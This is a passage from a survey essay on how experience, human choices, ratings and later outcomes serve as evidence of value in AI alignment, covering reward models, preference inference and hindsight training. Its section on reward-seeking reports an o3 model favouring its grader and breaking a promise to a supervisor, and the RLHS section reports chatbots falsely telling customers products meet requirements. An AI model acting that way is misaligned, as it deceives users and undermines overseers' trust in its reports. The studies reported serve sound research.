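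- Along with illness, money and children's behaviour, they recorded how people felt about their lives and how they interpreted what had happened.

More mothers than fathers agreed to take part, so the team analysed the two groups separately. Anderson faults Wallerstein's sample, which over-represented people who were coping badly, but doesn't blame her for thinking of divorce as "trauma", a word that both describes and evaluates. A fair sample would have shown how much loss there was.

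In Stewart's study, 70 per cent of the women judged that their personalities had improved since the divorce. Anderson calls this crucial support for seeing divorce as an opportunity for growth. The figure shows that many women saw divorce that way, but it is much weaker evidence about what divorce caused, because people like to think they have improved with age and the figure comes without a comparable one for women who stayed married.

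Her better evidence that the conclusions weren't predetermined is how the team handled results they disliked. Some children seemed to suffer from regular visits by their fathers. The researchers were unhappy with this, so they investigated further and found that the harm arose where the parents were still fighting, because the visits led to regular arguments. In those families, spontaneous visits worked better. The team then decided that findings they welcomed deserved the same scrutiny. One was that divorced mothers were better adjusted if they worked full-time. Closer analysis showed that this held for mothers who had worked before the divorce, while those who had been at home did worse if they took a job.

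Treating welcome and unwelcome findings alike is a good rule, but it isn't a complete safeguard. A team that keeps dividing its sample into smaller groups will eventually find a pattern by chance, and it may stop when it finds one it considers acceptable. Testing a new sample would be the natural check on either kind of finding.

### Values inside the measures

The finances of divorced women are a harder case for the criterion. Other researchers had found that divorce left women worse off. Many women in Stewart's study agreed that their incomes had fallen but were pleased with the change, because they now controlled the money they had. Whether divorce was good for them financially depends on whether we measure income or control.

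Anderson accepts that a measure of well-being contains value judgements. She defends using people's own assessments by arguing that individuals have a special, though fallible, authority about how well their lives are going. Relying on these assessments didn't fix the result in advance, because the women could have said they were miserable. On her account, researchers use values to decide which evidence matters, then use that evidence to judge which answer is more likely to be true.

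This works within a single study. But two studies could each leave their result open and still reach opposite verdicts because one measured income and the other measured control. Neither study's data would settle which to prefer. The same problem arises in Allcott and colleagues' study of phone pouches. Its well-being measure could have gone up or down, but a parent who cares mainly about exam results could accept every figure and still give the well-being result little weight.

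Anderson thinks that experience can also count against a final value. Some people hold that firm parental authority is good in itself, so showing that it makes divorced mothers unhappy would not refute them. One mother in the study gave a different kind of reason for abandoning it. She said that family life needs a partner to share its adventures, and that without a husband it made more sense to include her children in decisions, while taking care not to treat them as adults. The old arrangement no longer felt to her like an orderly family. Anderson takes this as evidence that firm parental authority had stopped being valuable for its own sake in that household. She sees no contradiction, because something can be worth having for its own sake in some circumstances and not in others.

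A defender of parental authority could reply that the mother found the ideal hard to live up to alone, which doesn't show that it is a bad ideal. In the terms of Diane's example, the defender thinks the mother's change of heart was about equally likely whether the ideal is good or bad. Her experience is a reason to reconsider for anyone who thinks the change was more likely if the ideal is bad, and that probably includes many people who value parental authority but don't treat it as beyond question.

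### Values as evidence

Clough thinks the appeal to feelings is unnecessary because value judgements themselves meet the three conditions: they have content, we can reflect on them without letting them dictate our other conclusions, and experience can show them to be wrong. She concludes that they are empirical hypotheses. *Using Values as Evidence When There's Evidence For Values* (Clough 2020) develops this into a general approach in which a value that experience supports well can support a scientific hypothesis, just as a well-supported factual belief can. She argues that we learn when to call something "awesome" much as we learn when to call it "hot", by talking with other people about things we encounter together.

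Her main example is the feminist claim that women, like men, can have needs and concerns outside their families. Research on gender roles supports this claim, which also helped Stewart's team ask better questions. The philosopher Miriam Solomon had objected that nobody has begun to work out how to count the successes and failures of a value across different fields. Clough replies that this is a problem for vague values, such as a preference for complex theories, but that more specific values can be tested.

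Clough's example, that many women want more than family life, looks like a plain description. Someone could accept it and still deny that what these women want matters. Clough anticipates this objection and suggests that the claim seems purely factual only because the evidence for it is now so strong. That may explain why few people dispute the claim, but it doesn't show that women should be able to have what they want.

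Linda Alcoff asked what facts could ever lead us to give up the commitment to women's autonomy, and argued that such a commitment should not be revisable. Clough answers that people acquired this commitment through experience, and that it is so well connected to other beliefs that a great deal would have to turn out false before we dropped it. Clough's example of a feminist belief that did change is Betty Friedan's claim, from the 1960s, that women would be free from oppression once they left the home and became breadwinners. bell hooks pointed out that many women of colour already worked outside the home and were still oppressed. Her evidence corrected a belief about how to end oppression, but nobody revised the judgement that oppression is bad. Without that judgement, the evidence would have had no bearing on what feminists should want.

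Even if people can revise their values in response to evidence, perhaps they seldom do. Audrey Yap has criticised the approach for idealising the role of evidence in political argument. Mills, again imagining how Anderson's opponents would reply, gives an example that supports Yap's criticism. Anderson had cited the disillusionment of communists in Eastern Europe as a case of learning from experience, but millions of communists elsewhere went on believing for decades despite having newspapers and books about Soviet life. The opponents would conclude that people are more likely to be dogmatic about values than about facts, because values are so closely tied to their self-image. Clough answers that scientists have been dogmatic about plain facts too. Both can be right, and researchers could study whether people are dogmatic about values more often than about facts.

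### The evolutionary challenge

Mills's examples concern feelings that a particular society had distorted. Evolutionary debunking arguments raise the possibility that everyone's feelings are similarly distorted. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad 2024) illustrates the idea with a thought experiment. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learn that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true (one species of baobab does grow wild there), but you have lost your justification, because the pill would have made you believe it whether or not it was true.

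The debunking argument replaces the pill with natural selection. Selection strongly shaped our values by favouring whatever helped our ancestors reproduce. The philosopher Sharon Street argues that we have no reason to think knowing the truth about value would have helped them. If so, our values would be correct only by a remarkable coincidence. In Diane's case, the debunker claims that evolution would have made people miserable when they faced hostility and lost status, whether or not such a life was bad. Her misery should then be equally likely whether or not the career is worthwhile, so it is no evidence either way.

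Dale and Saad distinguish arguments against all our values from arguments against particular ones. They consider the first kind arguably the least plausible, because when an argument would overturn so much of what we believe, it can be more reasonable to reject the argument than to give up those beliefs. A narrower argument might target selfishness, or the belief that other species matter less than ours, and leave us the rest of our values to correct the error. Narrow arguments fit well with Anderson's view because they use a factual discovery about where a feeling came from to discount it, much as Sharon did with Diane's disappointment.

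Another reply is that what is good for Diane depends on her own attitudes, so it doesn't matter how she acquired them. Nobody tries to debunk etiquette by pointing to the origins of our attitudes, since those attitudes settle what counts as polite. Dale and Saad warn that this reply only partly protects value judgements from debunking. Suppose moral truths are whatever people would accept after fully informed reflection. If learning about evolution would lead them to drop the belief that wasting food is always wrong, then the evolutionary facts count against that belief even on this view.

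An AI system aligned with human preferences may therefore inherit preferences that deserve to be discounted. Dale and Saad imagine that people turn out to be biased against digital minds because of the kinds of co-operation open to our ancestors. This discovery would undermine a decision to ignore digital minds' preferences. But they also doubt that developers could easily train a system to respond to good debunking arguments and resist bad ones. A system that learned to reject prejudice against other species as a product of tribal instincts might also discard everything else that comes from those instincts, perhaps including the well-founded belief that friends and family are important. A debunking argument could have this effect even if it were unsound.

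### Whose experience counts

Diane could consult her own feelings. People disagree about whether current AI systems have feelings, and some critics hold that a system without experience cannot judge at all. An AI system might still use evidence about value that comes from people's experience.

*Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, an essay on the AI alignment research website Alignment Forum, gives an account of how people use experience to judge what they value. It builds on the proposal that our brains treat reward signals, such as pleasure and disgust, as evidence about our values. On this view, we learn about our values only through these signals, as we learn about Harry Potter only through books and films. The proposal uses the example of a Mexican dish called escamoles. You try it and like it, so you conclude that you value it. Then you learn that escamoles are ant larvae, feel disgusted,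 and lower your estimate of how much you value the dish. When you hear that they are healthy, you raise your estimate without any new feeling, because you already value health. You then reflect that people recoil from insects automatically, which makes your disgust weak evidence about what you value, so you partly discount it.

This describes well how someone can be wrong about their own values and find out, but it does less to show what is valuable. A sadist who learns from his pleasure that he values cruelty has learned something about himself, but this doesn't make cruelty any better. There also may not always be something fixed to learn about, since a person's desires may change over time. The Harry Potter essay itself calls human values "fictional" in the sense that they don't represent a physical thing in the world.

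The account also does not carry over directly to a language model. A good meal of escamoles leaves you with a belief about them. Developers speak of rewarding a model too, but a high score in training does not necessarily leave the model with a belief about why its answer was better.

The more promising source is what people report. Stewart and her colleagues didn't have to get divorced to learn from people who had, and a doctor who has never had a migraine can learn from patients that it is bad. Reports are weaker evidence than the experience itself, as Diane's example can illustrate. Suppose that people in her position say they are miserable 80 per cent of the time when they are, and 10 per cent of the time when they aren't. An observer who starts with Diane's original numbers should then put the chance that she reports misery at 0.17 if the career is worthwhile and 0.52 if it isn't. After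 hearing only her complaint, the observer's confidence that the career is worthwhile should fall from 0.8 to about 0.57, whereas Diane's own fell to 0.4. If people complained equally often whether they were miserable or not, the report shouldn't change the observer's confidence at all.

So an AI system doesn't obviously need feelings of its own to have evidence about value. It needs reports that depend on what people went through, and some information about who is reporting. A model trained on internet accounts of divorce may have Wallerstein's problem on a huge scale, because people who write about their divorces are not a fair sample of divorced people. Interviews from a study like Stewart's, placed in the prompt, would be a better basis. The women's reports would still reflect whatever they had adapted to, and the model would need a bridge premise about how much their own assessments count.

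Clough's theory would make it harder for AI systems to test value judgements against experience. She holds that beliefs get their meaning from interaction with other people and a shared world, and a system that had only processed text might lack the right kind of interaction. Dewey's method also requires someone to act on the judgement and find out what happens, so a store of reports isn't enough. A system could do part of this through the people it advises. If it recommends the lactose-free ice cream, it can say beforehand what would count against the recommendation, and ask the next day how it went.

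## Human choices and ratings as evidence of value

Developers usually rely on evidence they can collect quickly, such as which of two answers someone picks or whether a labeller thinks a comment breaks the rules. A system learns more slowly if it recommends something, such as lactose-free ice cream, and asks the person about it the next day. Smart and colleagues found that 90 per cent of the alignment papers they read treat values as measurable.

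### Why choices might count

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, trace the use of human choices as evidence of value to the economic theory of revealed preferences, which holds that we can work out what people want from what they choose. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gives the theory mathematical support. It shows that if someone's preferences are consistent in certain ways, we can describe that person as maximising the expected value of a single numerical scale, called utility. One condition is that someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to cocoa also prefers tea to cocoa.

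Inferring what is good for people from what they want requires a further premise. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) reports the usual premise, that people's well-being rises as they satisfy more of their preferences, so satisfaction can serve as a proxy for welfare. There are good reasons to use this proxy. People generally know things about their own lives that no observer knows, and Anderson trusts the divorced women's assessments for a similar reason. A rater may recognise the clearer of two explanations without being able to define clarity. A developer who learns from many people's choices also depends less on her own values than one who writes a list of principles.

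That last advantage depends on whose choices she collects. Smart and colleagues found that 91 per cent of the papers do not refer to any specific group whose values a system should follow. In one exception, the OpenAI researchers who trained GPT-3 to follow instructions acknowledged that their method reflected the preferences of a particular group, mostly their own labellers and researchers.

### Turning comparisons into scores

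To learn from choices, a developer needs a theory of how people choose. The most common one in AI research, according to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, is that people tend to choose what they want most but sometimes slip. The probability of choosing an option *c* rises with its expected utility *U*:

$$P(c) \propto e^{\beta U(c)}$$

The number *β* measures how reliably people choose what they want. At zero they choose at random, and as it grows they almost always pick the better option. With only two options, A and B, this becomes

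$$P(A) = \frac{e^{\beta U_A}}{e^{\beta U_A} + e^{\beta U_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (U_A - U_B)}}$$

If we write *r* for *βU*, this is the standard reward-model formula, which statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model.

Suppose a half-trained reward model gives a careful answer about phone bans a score of 1.2 and a vague but confident one a score of 0.4. The careful answer leads by 0.8, so the predicted probability that a rater will prefer it is

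$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.8}} \approx 0.69$$

A rater now picks the careful answer. Training adjusts the scores to make that choice more probable, and the adjustment is larger when the choice had a lower predicted probability. Here the predicted probability was 0.69, which is 0.31 short of 1. With a step size of 0.5, the careful answer's score rises by about 0.155 and the vague one's falls by the same amount. The lead grows to 1.11 and the predicted probability to 0.75. If the rater had picked the vague answer, the shortfall would have been 0.69, and the scores would have moved more than twice as far in the other direction. In practice, developers adjust the network that produces the scores, so each comparison also affects the scores of similar answers, which is how a reward model can score answers that nobody has compared.

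With enough raters, one answer's lead in score over another settles at the value that predicts how the raters split. If 69 out of 100 prefer the careful answer, the best-fitting lead is ln(69/31), or about 0.8. But that lead could mean that all 100 slightly prefer the careful answer and some chose the other by mistake, or that 69 care strongly about accuracy and 31 about confidence. The formula treats the minority as noise. It also uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten to both changes nothing, and a reward model fitted this way can rank two answers without any evidence that either is good.

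The sign of *β* is also ambiguous. The choices determine only the product *β*(*U<sub>A</sub>* − *U<sub>B</sub>*), which stays the same if we reverse the signs of both *β* and the utility difference. The data would therefore look identical if raters wanted the vague answer but reliably picked the one they wanted less. Users of the formula rule this out only by assuming that *β* is positive.

### The same behaviour from opposite goals

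Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that this problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which scores outcomes and actions by how much the person wants them, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into behaviour, including any mistakes. The result is the person's policy *π*, meaning what he or she would do in every situation:

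$$p(R) = \pi$$

An observer who wants to know a person's goals has to work backwards from *π* to *R*. Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer already knows *π* completely, so that further observation could not help. Even then every possible *R* fits, because we can always pair it with a planner that ignores *R* and produces *π* anyway. We can also reverse both parts. Let −*p* be the planner that treats any set of goals as *p* would treat their opposites. Then

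$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

If a woman drinks whenever she is thirsty, her choices alone don't show whether she wants to quench her thirst and succeeds, or wants to stay thirsty and fails every time.

Scientists often choose between rival explanations by preferring the simplest, which would help here only if the perverse explanations were more complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the goals. The reversed explanation is barely longer, since it needs little more than two extra minus signs. Another absurd explanation, in which the woman's only goal at each moment is to do exactly what she does, is about as short as possible. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to generate her behaviour, and this one contains hardly anything else.

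A realistic account has to specify where people go wrong and by how much. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic account would have to separate the influence of the digits from how much each person actually wanted the chocolate. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a preference for simplicity would favour the absurd accounts. They prove their results about the absurd and reversed accounts for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They argue only informally that realistic accounts are more complex, and call this a conjecture.

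A poker game shows how the same choice can fit different goals and beliefs. Alice has a hand that only four tens would beat, and she calls Bob's bet. Calling makes sense if she wants money and is relying on the odds. It also makes sense if she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and has taken his confidence as a sign that he holds the four tens. We could learn more by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards, but only if we assume that she doesn't systematically act against her own goals.

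Armstrong and Mindermann present their result as an instance of Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". The comparison is a little loose, because what Alice wants is a fact about Alice. The result shows that her behaviour alone is not enough to discover that fact, but not that it is impossible to discover.

### Assumptions that remove the ambiguity

People constantly judge one another's goals, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that we share assumptions about how people plan, and that these assumptions did not come from observation. An observer who thinks that a planner and its reverse are equally likely will expect the woman to drink equally often whatever her goals. Her drinking is then no evidence of what her goals are, just as misery is no evidence either way for Diane's colleague. An observer who considers reversed planners very unlikely can learn a lot about her goals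 by watching her.

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that people choose what they want, apart from random slips. This assumption is enough to settle whether a choice shows what someone wants or what they want to avoid. But people's mistakes are often systematic. If raters regularly mistake length for thoroughness, a reward model trained on their choices will give long answers higher scores, as if people valued length.

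Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer to assume that people use their limited time, memory and attention sensibly. A rater who stops reading halfway through an answer is then probably saving effort, so we needn't conclude that she wants to be misinformed. They suggest that this assumption may succeed where simplicity fails. Armstrong and Mindermann were less hopeful about related proposals, which they thought extremely difficult to carry out. They also objected that the proposals treat human goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

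Armstrong and Mindermann call all such assumptions normative, but some are more normative than others. Psychologists can test how much people remember, but they can't test in the same way whether a considered choice should count for more than an impulsive one, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it should. Suppose a pupil checks her phone forty times during a lesson and wishes in the evening that she hadn't. Even with an accurate record of both facts, we would still have to decide which better reflects what she values. Most people would probably choose the regret. That is a reasonable bridge premise, but it ranks reflection above impulse, and we can't derive that ranking from her behaviour.

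### Asking about facts and asking about rules

Developers can avoid some of this guesswork by asking people for their judgement, but people's answers depend on what they are asked. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented four codes: a dress code, a policy for school meals, a code for dogs in apartment buildings and guidelines for online comments. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. The researchers collected 2,000 images or comments for each code, and 20 online workers labelled each item in each of two conditions.

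In the descriptive condition, the workers saw no rule and said whether each feature was present. The researchers counted any "yes" as a violation. In the normative condition, the workers read the rule, said whether the item broke it and ticked the features that justified their answer. Logically, the two procedures should give the same result.

The workers found fewer violations when they judged the rule directly than when they gave descriptive labels. The average difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, but between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. Labels differed significantly between the two conditions for 37.8 per cent of the meals and 3.5 per cent of the comments. Among meals on which the descriptive labels were already divided, about 63 per cent differed significantly.

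One possible explanation is that people judge "high skin exposure" differently once they know the outfit is for an office. Balagopalan and colleagues therefore repeated the descriptive questions with this kind of context, still without a rule, and the difference remained. They suggest that the workers were giving people the benefit of the doubt, because wrongly finding a violation could harm someone in a way that a wrong description would not.

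Suppose a labeller applying a rule against large dogs is 60 per cent sure that a dog counts as large. If both kinds of error are equally bad, she should call it large whenever she is more than 50 per cent sure. If wrongly finding a violation is twice as bad as missing one, she should find a violation only when she is more than 67 per cent sure. She can therefore call the dog large and still let it stay. The study did not directly test whether labellers reason this way, but if they do, the normative labels reflect a judgement about how bad each kind of error is, which nobody can recover from the descriptive labels.

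The difference carried over to AI systems. Classifiers that Balagopalan and colleagues trained on descriptive labels were worse at predicting people's judgements about the rules, and they wrongly reported violations more often. The average loss of accuracy was comparable to corrupting 20 to 40 per cent of the training labels, or discarding 50 to 95 per cent of the data. So a company that trains a system to detect obscene language and then uses it to enforce its comment policy may end up with a system that is stricter than the people it was meant to imitate. The company could avoid this by asking labellers whether comments break the policy, or at least by testing the system on labels collected that way.

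None of this shows that the lenient labels were correct. A school with a diabetic pupil might reasonably want the strict labels for its meals. The difference may also be larger or smaller elsewhere, because the codes were simple and all the labellers came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

### What people do and what they approve of

People bluff, retaliate and hold grudges, but they may still give a low rating to an answer that recommends doing so. A model trained on ratings might therefore become worse at predicting what people do. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tested this with 120 pairs of models. Each pair had a base model, trained only to predict text, and an aligned version that its developer had trained further, typically on human preferences. The researchers gave both models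 the record of a game up to the point where a real person had to decide, then compared the models' predicted probabilities with what the person did. The 10,050 decisions came from multi-round games, including bargaining over money, buying from a seller who might be lying and the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

The base model predicted people's choices better than the aligned models did in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. The aligned models predicted better in simpler situations, with the advantage in 57 of 71 comparisons on games that people played only once and 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries. In bargaining, the aligned models' predictions were better in 61 first-round comparisons and worse in 32, but in later rounds they were better in 4 and worse in 82.

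Shapira and colleagues explain this by saying that training shifts a model towards behaviour that raters approve of. In the standard theory, the aligned model's probability for a response *x* depends on the base model's probability and the reward score:

$$\pi_{\text{aligned}}(x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(x)\, e^{r(x)/\lambda}$$

Here *λ* determines how closely training keeps the model to its starting point. Suppose a base model gives a 30 per cent chance that a cheated player will retaliate and a 70 per cent chance that she will forgive. If forgiveness scores 2 points higher and *λ* is 1, the odds of forgiveness rise about sevenfold, and the predicted chance of retaliation falls to about 5 per cent. The aligned model would then greatly underestimate retaliation among players who retaliate 30 per cent of the time.

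It is uncertain whether approval is the cause, because the researchers did not ask anyone which moves they approved of. They tested for "normative" by measuring how closely predictions for one-off games matched the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The aligned models' predictions matched it better, with an average correlation of 0.41 against 0.28 for the base models. But an equilibrium is a poor measure of approval. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, it requires both players to betray each other, which raters would be unlikely to approve of. The study does show that further training usually made these models worse at predicting people who had a history with their opponent. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that a model trained on what people rate highly can predict what they choose.

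### Learning to please the grader

Training on grades can also teach a model about its grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, gives an example in which a user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered 4.

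Such a model is usually hard to detect, because graders mostly reward what developers want. Højmark and colleagues therefore gave copies of the same model opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on thousands of invented articles and memos in which the grader rewards a certain coding style and users prefer the alternative. They trained another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If *f* is the style, the measure is

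$$\text{gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{users don't}) - \text{rate}_f(\text{users want } f,\ \text{grader doesn't})$$

A positive gap means that the model favours what the grader prefers over what users prefer. The documents had to describe these preferences as conflicting, because a model that learned only the grader's preference might treat it as the users' preference too.

The researchers applied this method to four snapshots of o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two of these other parties against each other.

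In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task. The late snapshot broke its promise 87 per cent of the time after learning from documents that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. When the documents reversed these preferences, it broke its promise 9 per cent of the time. The early snapshot did so 40 and 24 per cent of the time, so the gap widened from 16 to 78 points between the two snapshots. The late snapshot already broke its promise close to 87 per cent of the time before it saw any of the documents, and it became much more honest when it believed that honesty would earn a reward.

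This is good evidence that training on grades can teach a model to side with its grader. The method also gave sensible results on two other models, which the safety organisation Redwood Research had trained in a way that led them to cheat on coding tests. The average gap rose from 33 to 86 points in one and from 2 to 15 in the other. But the trend over training comes from a single run, and most of the tests were short programming tasks. The grader in the documents was an automated program for scoring code, so it is unclear how strongly training on human ratings has the same effect. If it does, a model could learn to exploit its raters' weaknesses, such as a liking for confident answers, and its high ratings would be poor evidence that it gives good advice.

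### Are preferences good enough?

Critics think that preferences are flawed evidence of value even before a system is trained on them. According to *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), preferences mix values indiscriminately with other signals. Spizzirri makes a similar complaint about records of choices. Li adds that people can be misinformed and that they adapt their preferences to what they can get. People's actions also often differ from their stated preferences.

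Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from reasons and from values such as honesty or health, so preferences are not basic. Without the reasons, we can't tell how a preference should extend to a new case. They also doubt that people always have a preference to report. For example, someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option without being indifferent, since a slightly higher salary abroad wouldn't settle the matter. If a researcher makes her choose, scores fitted to her choice will still rank one option above the other.

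Defenders can accept most of these examples. They hold that what matters is a person's informed preferences, meaning what she would want if she knew more, and that a misinformed choice is weak evidence of these. Researchers can also keep several scores instead of one, and leave some options unranked. *Full-Stack Alignment* objects that such repairs bring in evaluative concepts from outside the theory of preferences. That is true of "informed", as it was of the decision to trust the pupil's regret over her impulse. But the objection counts only against the view that values are nothing more than preferences. Someone who treats preferences as evidence about values needs a bridge premise anyway, and can agree that copying people's values is a fallacy but still use the data as evidence.

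The critics also need people's judgements. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to follow standards suited to their roles, such as the standard for a good assistant, which everyone with a stake would negotiate and agree on. Finding out what people would agree to requires asking them, so the practical disagreement is largely about what to ask. "Which answer do you prefer?" and "Which answer meets the standard for a good assistant?" may get different replies, much as questions about features and rules did. Developers could also ask raters for their reasons and give them time to check the facts, or wait to ask until the raters have seen how the advice turned out.

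## Later outcomes as evidence of good judgement

A customer who rates a shopping chatbot at the end of the conversation has to guess how the purchase will turn out, but one who waits a month can report what happened. Many value judgements include a forecast. "This television is the right one for you" implies that you will be content with it, and "this idea is worth pursuing" implies that work on it will lead somewhere. Dewey wanted people to test such judgements by acting on them. Developers can do something similar on a large scale by recording the outcomes of thousands of judgements and training a model to favour the kind that turned out well. The resulting model has a better claim to be grounded than one trained on first impressions, because a well-written answer can improve a first impression without making the television any better.

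### Rating advice with hindsight

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that ordinary preference training can teach a chatbot to mislead people because people rate its answers too early. In one example, a customer insists on a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three for sale has it. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings tells the customer that two of them do.

Suppose that a television with 8K is worth 1 to the customer, a television without it −1, and leaving empty-handed 0. If she is 95 per cent sure that the chatbot is right, the value she expects from buying is

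$$0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times (-1) = 0.90$$

An honest answer would leave her with nothing, which is worth 0, so she rates the false answer higher at the time. Once the television arrives, the false answer turns out to be worth −1, while the honest one is still worth 0.

Liang and colleagues express the difference as two averages. Let *s* be the true state of the world, such as whether the television has 8K, and let *z* be the customer's state of mind after the conversation. *U* is how well things will then go for her:

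$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}[U(s, z)] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim W}[U(s, z)]$$

The foresight value uses *b*, the customer's beliefs about the world, which the chatbot can influence. The chatbot can therefore improve its rating either by giving better advice or by raising her hopes. The hindsight value uses *W*, a separate world model's predictions of what will happen. Developers can leave the sales talk out of that model's prompt, so that the conversation still affects what the customer buys but not the model's prediction of what that product will turn out to be.

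Liang and colleagues, whose paper the Association for Computational Linguistics published in July 2026, call their method Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation. It works as follows:

1. The chatbot receives the features and prices of three products. A larger language model plays a customer who has a requirement but cannot see the features, and so has to ask.
2. After the conversation, the customer buys one of the products or leaves.
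3. The world model supplies the outcome. With "partial hindsight" the customer learns about the product it bought, and with "oracle hindsight" it learns all the facts.
4. The customer compares two shops in this way and picks the one that served it better.
5. The developers train the chatbot on these choices with the usual methods.

The simulation avoids exposing real people to the consequences of bad advice, but it may be inaccurate. Suppose the world model wrongly predicts 30 per cent of the time that the television will have 8K. The false answer is then worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, which is still worse than the honest answer. A more persuasive chatbot would make the customer more confident, but it would not change the 30 per cent, so it would not receive a higher reward. However, a world model that was wrong more than half the time would reward the false answer. A chatbot could also learn to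 recommend whatever the world model consistently overrates, even though it did not cause the error.

Liang and colleagues tried the method on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. In the shopping tests, they trained a small model, Llama-2-7B, on immediate ratings until its average rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1. The real value of its advice to customers, on a similar scale, was −0.71. Training with partial hindsight lowered the average rating to 0.41 but raised the real value to 0.18. When the small model served as its own, less accurate world model, the real value was still 0.12.

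They also recruited 200 people to shop with one of two chatbots. At first, the participants rated the chatbots almost equally, at 3.74 out of 5 for the one trained on immediate ratings and 3.69 for the one trained with hindsight. After they learned whether their purchases met the requirement, the first chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. The regret rate was 64 per cent with the first chatbot and 23 per cent with the second. This is strong evidence that people can rate bad advice highly before they see its results. But the purchases were imaginary and the researchers assigned the requirements, so the experiment did not test whether 8K was worth wanting.

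People also revise their ratings in ordinary life. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, gave eight people a browser extension that prompted them to rate conversations with chatbots. It prompted them again when it detected a related event, such as a booking confirmation after a conversation about travel. Over two weeks, the participants reconsidered 71 conversations. When they changed their minds about how far to trust an answer, they mostly trusted it less, often because they had checked it against other sources. Eight people are too few to show how common this is.

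Hindsight can also miss a fault that the customer never discovers. In one test, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models qualified, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight mentioned only the $950 one, and the customer bought it. The racks were adjustable, as promised, and with partial hindsight the customer had no way to find out that the other model was $180 cheaper.

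### Citations as a later verdict

It is harder to say what counts as a good outcome for a research idea. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, use citations. They define the impact of a paper *p* as the total number of citations it can expect to receive, where *c<sub>t</sub>* is the number in year *t*:

$$I(p) = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}[c_t(p)]$$

Raw citation counts would favour older papers and busier fields. Tong and colleagues therefore formed 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers. The two papers in each pair came from the same field and about the same time, but one had clearly more citations. They trained a model, Scientific Judge, to read the two titles and abstracts, reason about them and pick the paper with more citations. The model received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

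In tests, an answer counted as correct only if the judge picked the right paper in both orders of presentation. Training raised the larger version's accuracy from 69.7 to 82.7 per cent, slightly above the 81.6 per cent scored by GPT-5.4 Thinking, a much more general model. It scored 83.1 per cent on papers from 2025, after the training period. The improvement also persisted when both papers in a pair were linked to the same academic, so recognition of famous names alone does not explain it.

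The judge was even more accurate at predicting which of two conference submissions had received higher review scores (88.5 per cent) and which of two papers had attracted more attention online (86.3 per cent). Tong and colleagues see this as a sign that the judge has learned something general about scientific value, but we would expect the same results if it had learned which topics are popular. In an example they print, the judge compares papers on "citation momentum" and how quickly each topic is changing, which are sensible grounds for predicting citations but little evidence of whether either paper is any good.

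They then used a smaller version of the judge to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, to propose ideas. For each published paper, the thinker writes a group of *G* follow-up ideas, and the judge compares every idea with every other. An idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

$$\text{reward} = \frac{\text{comparisons won}}{G - 1}$$

With eight ideas there are 28 comparisons, and an idea that wins five of its seven gets about 0.71.

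Three other language models, voting by majority, preferred the larger thinker's ideas to those of its untrained version 81.5 per cent of the time. However, a thinker trained with an ordinary model as its judge, without the citation training, won 73.0 per cent of the time, so nearly three-quarters of the gain over an even split did not depend on citations. Tong and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody carried out the ideas, so although the judge's training used a real outcome, the evidence for the thinker is other models' opinions.

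### What journals chose to publish

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, object that citations take years to accumulate, so a reviewer who has to decide today can't use them, and that they depend on authors' networks and the journal's prestige. Gong and colleagues instead trained models on where papers in eight social sciences had been published. In management, experts on the team sorted 19 journals into four tiers. A model then learned to predict a paper's tier from a short pitch that gave its research question and theory, but not its methods, results, authors or journal.

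The management test compared the models with 48 journal editors and editorial board members and with 174 junior researchers. It had 120 pitches, 30 from each tier.

| Judge | Correct tier (%) |
|---|---|
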